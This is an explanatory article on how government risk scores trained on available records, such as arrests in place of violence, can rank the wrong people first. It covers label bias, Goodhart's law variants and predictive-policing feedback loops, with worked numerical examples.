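# Proxy objectives in government AI: when a public-safety risk score follows the available data

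## From a public-safety goal to a number a model can predict

Police forces, probation departments, child-protection services and immigration agencies have more cases than their staff can investigate, and many use a risk score to decide which cases come first. A risk score is a number, often a probability, that a statistical model computes for a person, a place or a case from records an agency already holds. To build the model, analysts collect past cases with known outcomes, and a computer fits a rule that links the facts on file to those outcomes. Staff then apply the rule to new cases. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lived in places that used such tools in criminal courts.

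An agency wants less violence or fewer children in danger, but nobody keeps a complete record of either outcome. The agency does have records of arrests, past investigations and known addresses. A model trained on these records predicts what will be recorded. Even if its predictions are accurate, officers who rely on them can visit the wrong people.

### One score, from goal to action

A hypothetical county probation department supervises 10,000 people. Its mission objective, meaning what the department says the risk score is for, is to prevent serious violence. The department has to define serious violence before it can count it, so it settles on homicide, rape, robbery or aggravated assault that a supervised person commits within two years. This definition already excludes some harms, such as threats and minor assaults.

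The analysts then choose a target label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No complete record exists of violent acts by supervised people, but the department has arrest records, so the analysts choose "arrest for a violent offence within two years" and mark each past case 1 or 0. This label substitutes arrest for crime, and no later step reverses the substitution.

The input data are what the department knows about a person at the start: age, earlier arrests, missed appointments and home district. The model uses these to compute the score, which Liu and colleagues write as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the label Y is 1 for someone whose data are x. The department flags everyone whose score is above a threshold t. A department can choose a threshold by weighing false alarms against misses, or by what its budget allows. This one has officers for 100 people,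 so it sets t to flag 100 people.

The action is a weekly visit from an officer. A high score means that an arrest is likely, but it doesn't show that a visit would be useful. Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that steered unemployed people into job-search services based on how long a model expected them to claim benefits. That expected length was largely unrelated to how much the services helped.

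Suppose someone could rank the same 10,000 people by their real chance of committing serious violence. The proxy gap is the difference between that ranking and the ranking by chance of arrest.

### Measures of success, and what they count

Suppose police arrest 500 of the 10,000 for violence within two years. The base rate, the share of all cases with the outcome, is 5%. If 30 of the 100 flagged people are among those 500, the score's precision (the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome) is 30%, six times what random selection would give on average. Its recall, the share of all cases with the outcome that the system flagged, is 30 out of 500, or 6%. With only 100 places, recall could not exceed 20%. Recall can also be low in real systems. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model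 missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients.

All of these figures count arrests. Analysts normally test a model on past cases held back from training, but the labels on those cases come from the same police work. Passi and Barocas (2019) conclude in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when training and test data share the same errors, the performance figures measure how well the model predicts the label, and nobody can tell from them when it is wrong about the true outcome.

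The test does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. For example, two districts might each have 100 serious assaults, with police making an arrest in 60 cases in the first and 30 in the second. The recording rates, the shares of true events that enter the data, would be 60% and 30%, respectively, so a count of arrests would make the first district look twice as violent. A model could predict those arrests perfectly and still have poor construct validity as a measure of violence.

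Selective labels are a separate problem. They arise when outcomes exist only for cases in which an agency made a particular decision. If judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, the records show what those 700 did next but not what the other 300 would have done if released. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes only by making assumptions, such as that every kind of defendant had some chance of release, and that the file contains everything that both influenced the judge and bears on the outcome. The second assumption fails if a judge reacts to a defendant's demeanour.

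### Stand-in outcomes and stand-in inputs

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this field. A proxy label is an outcome that stands in for another, as when arrest stands in for crime. A proxy feature is an input that stands in for something else about a person, as when a home district carries information about race or poverty. The two need different remedies, because the model still predicts arrests if the probation department deletes the home district from its inputs, and it may still treat people from poor districts differently if the department finds a better label but keeps the home district.

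The two can overlap. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer could pick a target because it tracks race, just as it could pick an input for that reason. A label that is less accurate for one group than for another will produce a skewed model even when nobody intended it and no input mentions the group.

### Where data availability enters

Data availability, meaning how much data an agency already has or can easily get, affects a risk score through the outcomes on record, the people on record, and the people staff can reach.

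Much violence never comes to police attention. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports on the yearly survey in which the US government asks a national sample of people about crimes against them. Victims or others reported about 48% of violent incidents and about 30% of property crimes to police. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft, 40% for simple assault, and 24% for rape and sexual assault. The figures for single crimes deserve some caution. The one for rape and sexual assault was 46% a year earlier, and the 2024 estimates rest on half the usual sample because the government was testing a new questionnaire on the other half. The survey also depends on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

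Of the crimes that do reach police, many never lead to an arrest. Police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). "Cleared" includes some cases that police closed without an arrest, for instance because the suspect had died. These shares can't be multiplied by the survey's, because the survey counts simple assault and leaves out homicide, the FBI's violent-crime total does the reverse, and the years differ. But a crime produces no arrest label if it never reaches police or if police make no arrest.

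A uniform loss would do little harm to a ranking, but the loss varies. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Arrest rates differed substantially by offence and by place. For murder and rape, the rates within a state were similar for Black and White offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for White offenders, largely because police forces with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per offence. This is the opposite of the skew that critics of police data usually expect. Many researchers had regarded arrests for violence as the least biased label available, with some reason, since officers have less discretion over a robbery than over a drug offence and the racial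 make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that in arrest data. The study covers only incidents police knew about, and its estimates of the effect of race changed with the subset of crimes, so it is better evidence that arrest rates vary than of why they vary.

Police records also depend on how incidents come to light. Most recorded assaults are reported incidents, which police learn of when a resident calls. Drug offences are more often discovered incidents, which officers find because they were sent somewhere to look.

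The model can score only people who appear in the records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three choices in setting up a prediction task: the target, the inputs and the "prediction universe", roughly the set of cases the model is to score. The probation department's universe is people on probation. A violent man whom police have never arrested has no row in the table, so he has no score, and changing the threshold will not add him to the list. Someone who moved to the county last month may have a row with little in it, which can be mistaken for a clean record.

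The agency can also visit only the people it can find. Suppose the department has current addresses for 60 of its 100 flagged people. Officers visit those 60, but the other 40, who may have moved or lost their housing, get no visit however high their scores. This happens after the model has produced the scores, so no measure of the model's accuracy will show it.

### Why agencies settle for the data they have

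The best detailed account of how a poor label was chosen suggests that carelessness was not the cause. Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large US internet company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with bad credit who wanted a car loan. The subsidiary's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

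Nobody could measure quality, so the staff agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared records of their decisions, so the staff turned to credit scores instead. Federal law barred the firm from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and it had rough ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies", in which credit range stood in for the dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality.

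Free data from the tax authority did not help. Better data cost money, and the team could not tell whether it was worth buying until they had bought it. In the hardest range the model did little better than chance, and the firm eventually halted the project. Cost, legal access or the absence of any record determined each choice. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the switch, although it changed who would be offered to dealers. People below 500 might now never be offered, even if some dealers had financed such people before.

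This was one team in one company, with a product that never shipped, and a public agency works under other rules, but interviews from other fields suggest a similar pattern. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in health and education, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, resources and ease of transfer to other places. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had no such cut-off for validity, and often tolerated flaws in it if that made the work simpler or cheaper. If public agencies behave likewise, they will keep an easily predicted label that misses their goal and reject a more fitting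 one because it is hard to predict. The interviewees did think about validity, however, and some relaxed their standards expressly because little was at stake, a reason that would not apply to a police force.

Time and price also influence decisions in the public sector. Liu and colleagues describe how the US housing department told cities to standardise how they assess homeless people for help. Many cities adopted VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that was free to download. Later evaluations indicated that it failed to capture how vulnerable some people were, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

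Agencies can reasonably reply that they collected most of their data to run a service, bill an insurer or book a suspect, not to train a model. They can add that without a model, someone still has to choose by fixed categories or personal judgement, which may be worse. These are good arguments against demanding a perfect label, but an agency should still find out how far its label is from its goal.

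### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Discussions of proxies often cite three remarks from outside policing. One came from the economist Charles Goodhart at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had been setting targets for money supply growth based on past statistical relationships, and those relationships had broken down worst for the quantities the banks had targeted. Goodhart's law was that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant it as a throwaway line.

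The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to tell whether government programmes work. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011) states what is now called Campbell's law: the more heavily decisions depend on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. He did not conclude that such statistics are useless. He credits sociologists with a needed scepticism about crime rates, and psychologists with a willingness to use, critically, measures they knew to be partly biased.

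The most often quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

All three describe what happens once people start using a number to guide decisions. The proxy gap in the probation example doesn't depend on that pressure, because arrests missed much of the violence before anyone tried to predict them. Pressure can widen the gap, probably more for some parts of the goal than for others. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, observes that the parts of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to enter the measure, so the damage falls on whatever is hard to count. In policing, that would include the violence that victims seldom report.

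## Theory: how an accurate model can rank the wrong cases first

The probation department wants to rank people by their chance of committing serious violence, but its model ranks them by their chance of arrest. How much harm this does depends on how the recording rate varies from person to person.

Let p(x) be the true rate, the chance that a person whose data are x commits serious violence within two years. Let r(x) be the recording rate, here the chance that such a person's violence leads to an arrest. A person who did nothing can also enter the file through a mistaken arrest, and f(x) is the chance of that. The chance of a recorded event, q(x), is then

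q(x) = p(x) × r(x) + [1 − p(x)] × f(x).

If the records contain no false events, f(x) is zero and the formula simplifies to q(x) = p(x) × r(x). A model with unlimited data and no errors of its own learns q(x) exactly, so it ranks people by the true rate times the recording rate.

This often does no harm. If the recording rate is the same for everyone, the product puts people in the same order as the true rate, although every score is too low. The order is also right if the recording rate is higher for more dangerous people, as it might be if detectives work hardest on the worst crimes. The order can be wrong if the recording rate is higher for less dangerous people. If group A has a higher true rate than group B, the model wrongly ranks B first when the ratio of B's recording rate to A's is greater than the ratio of A's true rate to B's.

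### A worked example

Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In A, 10% of people commit one violent act each and police record 20% of those acts, so 20 of the 100 acts enter the records. In B, 5% of people commit one violent act each and police record 60% of those acts, so 30 of the 50 enter the records. The model learns rates of 2% for A and 3% for B, so it ranks B first even though A's true rate is twice as high.

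A test on new cases will confirm the ranking, because the new records will show the same 2% and 3% that the model predicted. Analysts often summarise a ranking by the AUC, the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In this example the AUC is about 0.55 for arrest, which the analysts can check, but about 0.41 for actual violence, which is what the department cares about.

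If the department has capacity for 1,000 visits, it will use them all on group B and reach 50 violent people. Visiting group A instead would have reached 100. The department's figures would make its choice look successful, because they would show 30 arrests in group B and 20 in group A.

A larger file would not help, because it would only estimate the 2% and the 3% more precisely. The error affects only comparisons between people with different recording rates. Everyone in group A has the same recording rate, so a model with more detail about A's members could still rank them correctly. A score can therefore be useful within one district even if it is misleading for comparing people across a county.

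### Two worlds with the same records

Now suppose police record every violent act in both groups, and the true rates are 2% for A and 3% for B. The records again contain 20 events in A and 30 in B, but this time the model's ranking of B first is correct.

| | True rate | Recording rate | True events | Recorded events | Who should come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal recording, group A | 10% | 20% | 100 | 20 | A |
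| Unequal recording, group B | 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | |
| Full recording, group A | 2% | 100% | 20 | 20 | |
| Full recording, group B | 3% | 100% | 30 | 30 | B |

Each person has the same chance of a record in both worlds, so any set of records is as likely in one world as in the other. The same is true of any number an analyst computes from the records, including every measure of accuracy. An analyst therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart using the records alone.

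Many other combinations of true rate and recording rate fit the same records. Group A could have any true rate from 2% upwards, provided its recording rate is 2% divided by that figure. The records give only a minimum true rate for each group, 2% for A and 3% for B. Given these records, A should come first exactly when B's recording rate is more than one and a half times A's. Someone with information from outside the police file, such as a survey of victims, can try to estimate the ratio between the two recording rates, and a later section covers the practical tests.

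Neither an agency's good accuracy on arrests nor a critic's evidence that police patrol B more heavily is enough to show whether the ranking is right. The extra patrols might raise B's recording rate by 20%, for example, when the ranking fails only if the increase exceeds 50%. The critic also can't assume that B's recording rate is higher, given what Fogliato and colleagues found about arrests for robbery and assault.

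### Why adding data can make the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an informative input may not improve a model's predictions when the label has a systematic error, which they call label bias. Analysts commonly give a model every input they have because they expect informative inputs to improve the predictions and the fitting procedure to ignore the rest.

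Suppose two men each have three arrests in the past two years. One lives in a heavily policed district where 60% of offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a district where 20% do. Three arrests therefore suggest about five offences by the first man and about fifteen by the second. If people's future offending tends to fall halfway between their own past figure and a general average of five, the first man will commit about five more offences and the second about ten. At the same arrest rates, that means about three more arrests for the first man and two for the second. A model that uses the district as an input will rank the first man higher, which is correct for arrests but wrong for offences. A model that uses only past arrests will give both men the same score, which is a smaller error.

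The general result compares two models. Both predict a proxy label Y′, such as arrest, when the analyst cares about a true outcome Y, such as violence. The simple model uses a set of inputs X, and the complex model uses X and something more, Z. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues measure each model's error as its average squared distance from Y, and prove that

error of complex model − error of simple model = gain − 2 × covariance.

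The gain is the amount by which Z reduces the unexplained variation in the proxy label, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, those the complex model scores higher also have higher values of Y. If the covariance is zero or negative, any Z that changes the predictions makes them worse. Even a positive covariance is not enough, because Z reduces the true error only if the covariance is more than half the gain.

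The paper gives a simpler condition for a single extra input that adds a fixed amount per unit to the complex model's prediction. The analyst should leave the input out if, among people alike on the other inputs, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or is correlated with the true outcome and the proxy in opposite directions. Policing meets this condition in the example of the two men because, when past arrests are equal, more policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences.

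Purely random error doesn't have this effect. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, adding inputs generally helps, consistent with the usual advice.

To see how often the condition might apply, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built an artificial population in which arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood, then varied how strongly neighbourhood influenced behaviour. A model that included neighbourhood as an input always predicted arrests better than one that left it out, but it predicted behaviour worse when neighbourhood only weakly influenced behaviour.

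They next took 25,918 real cases of people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both models predicted real rearrests. The complex model used age, the number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, and the simple model left out the district. Since nobody knows who reoffended, the researchers simulated new offences. Each person's chance of a new offence rose with past arrests, fell slightly with age, and changed by an amount ρ if the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The simple model predicted the simulated offences better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was positive and large enough.

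Whether the county should use neighbourhood as an input therefore depends on ρ, which the arrest file does not contain. Someone who believes that heavily policed districts have more repeat offenders can accept this analysis and still keep the input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge that the choice often rests on assumptions nobody can verify. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible, or otherwise checking how the choice changes over a range of plausible assumptions.

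Their other dataset included a more direct measure of the true target, medical need. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and these scores often predict future medical spending as a stand-in for need. The complex model used 150 inputs, and the simple one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The researchers counted how many of the chosen patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model chose more of these patients at every programme size, and it also chose more Black patients. This is better evidence than the simulated offences because the researchers did not invent the outcome. But the released data were synthetic, made to resemble confidential originals, and having three chronic diseases is still only a proxy for need.

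A police force following this advice has to decide which inputs to remove. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out that the earlier paper offered no method for choosing them. Removing one input may also achieve little if others carry the same information. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admission scores as the truth, and then added an artificial advantage for men to the labels. Gender was not an input to their models, but the inputs included numerical summaries of essays, letters and CVs, from which a separate model could identify an applicant's gender almost perfectly. As the artificial advantage grew, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to nearly zero. The paper's remedy is to keep only features that experts have defined in advance as relevant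 to the goal, such as coursework and work experience. This relies on the experts' judgment, and a list of relevant features for violence would probably include past arrests.

### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

In the examples so far, nobody has reacted to the score. Discussions of Goodhart's law, which concerns measures used as targets, often treat several mechanisms as one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a measure M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. A department that flags everyone above a threshold is in the same position.

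Regressional Goodhart arises because M equals G plus some noise. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a large upward error. Suppose a child-protection hotline scores incoming reports, and real danger and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. If both follow a bell curve, a report that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average in danger. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest of the four types, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since an analyst can use Bayes' rule to pull extreme scores back towards the average. If the errors are equally large for all cases, that correction lowers the high scores without changing which cases are at the top.

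In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those used to check the measure. A police force might find that addresses with more emergency calls are more dangerous, and then rank every address in the city by calls. The top of that list could be hospitals and care homes, whose staff call routinely, because the relationship held for ordinary houses but not at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The analysts may have fitted a rule that was too simple but worked well enough in the middle of the range, or the world may work differently at the extreme, so that even a correct rule for the middle doesn't apply there. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

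Causal Goodhart occurs only when the agency acts on the measure, whereas the first two mechanisms need only selection. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines it as a case where the proxy and the goal have a non-causal relationship, so intervening on one may not affect the other. The probation department might notice that people who miss appointments are more often violent, and start sending text reminders. Attendance improves. If missed appointments were only a sign of a chaotic life, the reminders do not reduce violence, and a missed appointment no longer has the same relationship to violence as when the analysts fitted the model. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of an agency changing its own measure, a planner uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind, which can happen even if the planner misunderstood nothing beforehand.

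Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Some of them adapt without any reward from the agency. For instance, parents who learn that hospital visits raise a family's risk score may avoid taking an injured child to hospital. Others respond to an incentive the agency offers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a police force rewards officers for the number of arrests, they may make more arrests for whatever offence is quickest to find, while robbery continues as before.

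### Which failures are Goodhart's law

The two-group example doesn't fit comfortably into any of the four categories. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between goal and measure to collapse. In the example, arrests ranked groups A and B in the wrong order before anyone built a model, so optimisation didn't cause the error.

The paper does include a related case, the ignored additional cause, in which the measure depends on both the goal and something else that the regulator has overlooked. Policing is such a cause of arrests. Manheim and Garrabrant count the result as a worse form of the regressional or extremal problem, and on that broad usage almost any flawed proxy is an instance of Goodhart's law. The online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original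 law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it is very broad.

The objection is fair, at least for public agencies. In the strict sense, Goodhart's law covers a measure that becomes less reliable because someone has made it a target, as in Goodhart's own case of the money supply. A label that was wrong from the start is a failure of construct validity.

Comparing a label with a better measure can show whether it was always wrong or decayed with use. A label that was always wrong will differ from the better measure even in data from before the system existed, while one that decayed will match it well in the early data and get worse after the agency began to use it. The two problems also need different remedies. Taking arrest counts out of officers' performance reviews may stop the decay, but it will not fix a label that missed half the violence to begin with. Replacing that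 label with a better one may not be enough either, because the new label can decay once people's careers depend on it.

An agency can have both problems, and they can be hard to separate in practice. Officers who visit flagged people create new records about them, so the recording rate changes over time. Researchers have studied this process by simulation.

### How selective can an agency be?

A strong correlation with the goal, often cited in defence of a proxy, describes the whole population, but an agency acts only on the cases at the top of the list. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine the correlation among these top cases. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them, and assume that ξ is independent of G. They then keep only the top fraction α of cases by M and let α shrink.

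The result depends on the tails of the distributions of danger and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly under a bell curve but much more slowly under a power law, as with very large fortunes. If errors have the heavier tail, a case with an enormous score probably has an enormous error and ordinary danger.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and examines two cases in which they are related. The table gives the main results of both papers, with "danger" as the goal.

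| Paper | Danger | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Bell curve | Bell curve, independent | Correlation among selected cases fades very slowly, and average danger keeps rising |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Evenly spread between two limits | Exponential, independent | Correlation reaches zero, and average danger levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Evenly spread between two limits | Power law, independent | Correlation turns negative, and average danger rises, then falls back to the population average |
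| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Power law | Power law, independent | Correlation approaches 1 if the error has the thinner tail, and turns negative if its tail is thicker |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Bell curve | Bell curve, related to danger | Correlation fades to zero, and average danger keeps rising |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, with the largest errors where danger is lowest | Average danger falls towards its minimum |

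"Weak" and "strong" have different meanings in the papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among the selected cases is near zero, and strong when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the terms mainly by what happens to the goal. They call the law benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the case of power-law error and evenly spread danger strong, but it is weak under the later definitions.

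The later definitions suit an agency better. If the correlation among flagged people is zero, the order within the list is worthless, but that hardly matters to a department that visits everyone on it. That department needs to know whether the people on the list are more dangerous than the people off it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, an agency should select at least about half of all cases, and if it is 0.99, at least 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the agency would need a correlation of 0.99995. The probation department flags 100 people out of 10,000, which is 1%, and no measure of human behaviour comes near that correlation.

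Other results in the same paper are much less alarming. If errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to pick out one case in tens of billions. In an example where danger and error both follow power laws, the harmful effect appeared only once selection was as strict as about one case in four million, far stricter than anything a county would use. The harsh rule therefore applies to an agency only if it has reason to think its errors have heavy tails and real danger does not.

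The results change again if error and danger are not independent. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve case, the average danger of selected cases grows in proportion to the threshold, provided that danger varies more than error does. If danger has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.5, each extra point on the threshold adds about 0.67 points of average danger when the two are unrelated. Dependence changes this only slightly, to about 0.62 if their covariance is 0.3 and about 0.78 if it is −0.3. In the other case, where the least dangerous get the largest errors, stricter selection drives average danger towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is the reverse of the earlier paper's result, in which heavy tails were the problem, so how error relates to danger can matter as much as how large the error gets.

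None of these set-ups describes the recording-rate problem well. In the two-group example, the discrepancy is the recorded rate minus the true rate, which is −8 percentage points for A and −2 for B. It is not independent of danger, because the more dangerous group has the larger error. It also can't have a heavy tail, because both rates lie between 0 and 1, though the discrepancy could have one if the score counted incidents or added up costs. The wrong group came first without any extreme selection, since the department only had to choose one half of the population over the other.

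The theorems mostly describe the limit as selection becomes ever stricter, whereas an agency has a fixed number of officers. They also don't account for people changing their behavior in response to the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they considered no malicious or adversarial player. Despite their titles, both papers deal with selection rather than the problem Goodhart had in mind, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target.

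Finally, to apply any of the theorems, an agency would need to know the distribution of its errors, which it could work out only by observing the goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a paper on general-purpose AI, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. A probation department faces the two-worlds problem again here, because the size of its errors depends on violence that never entered its files.

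## Simulation: what happens when the system's own findings become its training data

Recording rates stayed fixed in the two-group example, but they can change once an agency acts on its predictions, because officers patrol where the model predicts crime and the agency adds what they find to the data used for the next predictions. The resulting error is hard to measure in a real city, where nobody knows how much crime there is. In a simulation, researchers set the true crime rates, so they can measure how far the predictions move away from them. If the predictions do move away, the simulation's assumptions are enough to cause the error, but only evidence from a particular city can show whether it happened there.

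Most of these studies deal with places rather than people. Many use the algorithm of PredPol, a US company whose software marked the parts of a city that officers should patrol each day. PredPol was one of the few vendors to publish its method, so outsiders could test it.

### PredPol's aftershock model

The method comes from earthquake research. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary may likewise raise the chance of another one, since burglars tend to return to the same areas. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted rate of incidents in area r at time t as

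λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers every earlier incident i in that area and tᵢ is the time of the incident. The background rate is μ_r. Each past incident adds an amount that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. Over all future days, one incident adds θ further incidents in total.

For example, if θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, five burglaries directly lead to one more on average, and the effect of each halves about every seven days. In an area with a background rate of 0.05 incidents a day, a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 and one a week ago adds 0.010, so the predicted rate is 0.078. Officers go to the areas where the predicted rate is highest.

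The comparison with earthquakes is weak in one respect. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. But police learn of a crime only if an officer is there or someone calls.

### Two areas and one officer

To study the feedback exactly, Ensign and colleagues replaced the full model with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn contains balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B, and the share of each colour represents what the police currently believe about crime in the two areas. Each day goes as follows:

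1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and visits that area.
2. In the area, the officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

The second step is generous to the police, because it assumes that officers' findings reflect true crime rates perfectly.

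If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of A balls settles at a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, from no patrols in A to all of them. With 600 A balls and 400 B balls at the start, A almost always ends up with between 55% and 65% of patrols. The officer never learns that the crime rates are the same, because the area with more balls gets more visits and therefore more findings. An officer who chose the area by tossing a fair coin each day would learn that the rates are the same.

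If A's crime rate is 10% and B's is 11%, the urn will, with probability 1, send every patrol to B in the long run. Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because they think an area's share of police should match its share of crime, which would give A 47.6% of patrols. A police chief might disagree, because a single officer would discover the most incidents by going to B every day. The urn does at least rank the two areas correctly.

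But the order is right only because of the generous assumption in step 2. The outcome depends on how often officers discover crime in each area, whatever the true rates are. If A's true rate were 15% and officers discovered incidents on only 10% of visits there, every patrol would still end up in B.

Starting with ten balls of each colour and making one visit a day, the officer would need roughly 800 years, on the average path, before two thirds of patrols went to B. A larger difference between the areas shortens this time. Discarding old records does too, because recent findings then count for more. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated drug-use rates for areas of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, practically every patrol was going to the area with the most drug use.

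### Adding the incidents that residents report

Police data normally include reported incidents too, and residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w_d be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and w_r the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. Officers discover incidents at rates d_A and d_B, and residents report them at rates r_A and r_B. A's share of all reports is s = r_A / (r_A + r_B). The formula for the long-run share of patrols in A, which Ensign and colleagues call x*, needs one more quantity, the ratio of reporting to the difference in discovery:

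κ = w_r (r_A + r_B) / [w_d (d_B − d_A)].

Then

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ].

The table applies this to crime rates of 10% and 11%, assuming discovery and reporting both match the true rates. A's correct share is therefore s = 0.10 / 0.21 = 0.476.

| Step | Equal weights | Discovered incidents carry 95% |
|---|---|---|
| w_r (r_A + r_B) | 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 | 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.0105 |
| w_d (d_B − d_A) | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 |
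| κ | 21 | 1.105 |
| (1 + κ)/2 | 11 | 1.053 |
| sκ | 10 | 0.526 |
| A's share of patrols, x* | 11 − √111 = 0.464 | 1.053 − √0.582 = 0.290 |

With equal weights, A loses about one patrol in a hundred, too small a change for a police force to notice. With 95% of the weight on discovered incidents, A gets 29% of patrols instead of 48%. The feedback is therefore a serious problem mainly for offences that officers find themselves, such as drug possession, and a much smaller one for burglary.

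The error grows with the difference between the areas, but is still modest at equal weights. Two areas of Oakland have an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should get 56.7% of patrols. The formula gives it about 60%.

### Discounting findings from often-visited areas

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the prediction software's input without changing the software itself. When the officer discovers an incident, the researchers draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second ball has the other area's colour. If A gets 90% of visits, the filter keeps 10% of the incidents discovered in A and 90% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, both areas then gain balls at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people whom their sampling method was more likely to pick. Reported incidents need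 no filter, so the correction counts them in full, even those from the area the officer did not visit.

With this filter, the urn converged to the true shares. The researchers also tested the filter on PredPol's own algorithm, training it on the previous 180 days of data and repeating a simulated year 300 times. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split. With it, they stayed around the correct split but were still noisy.

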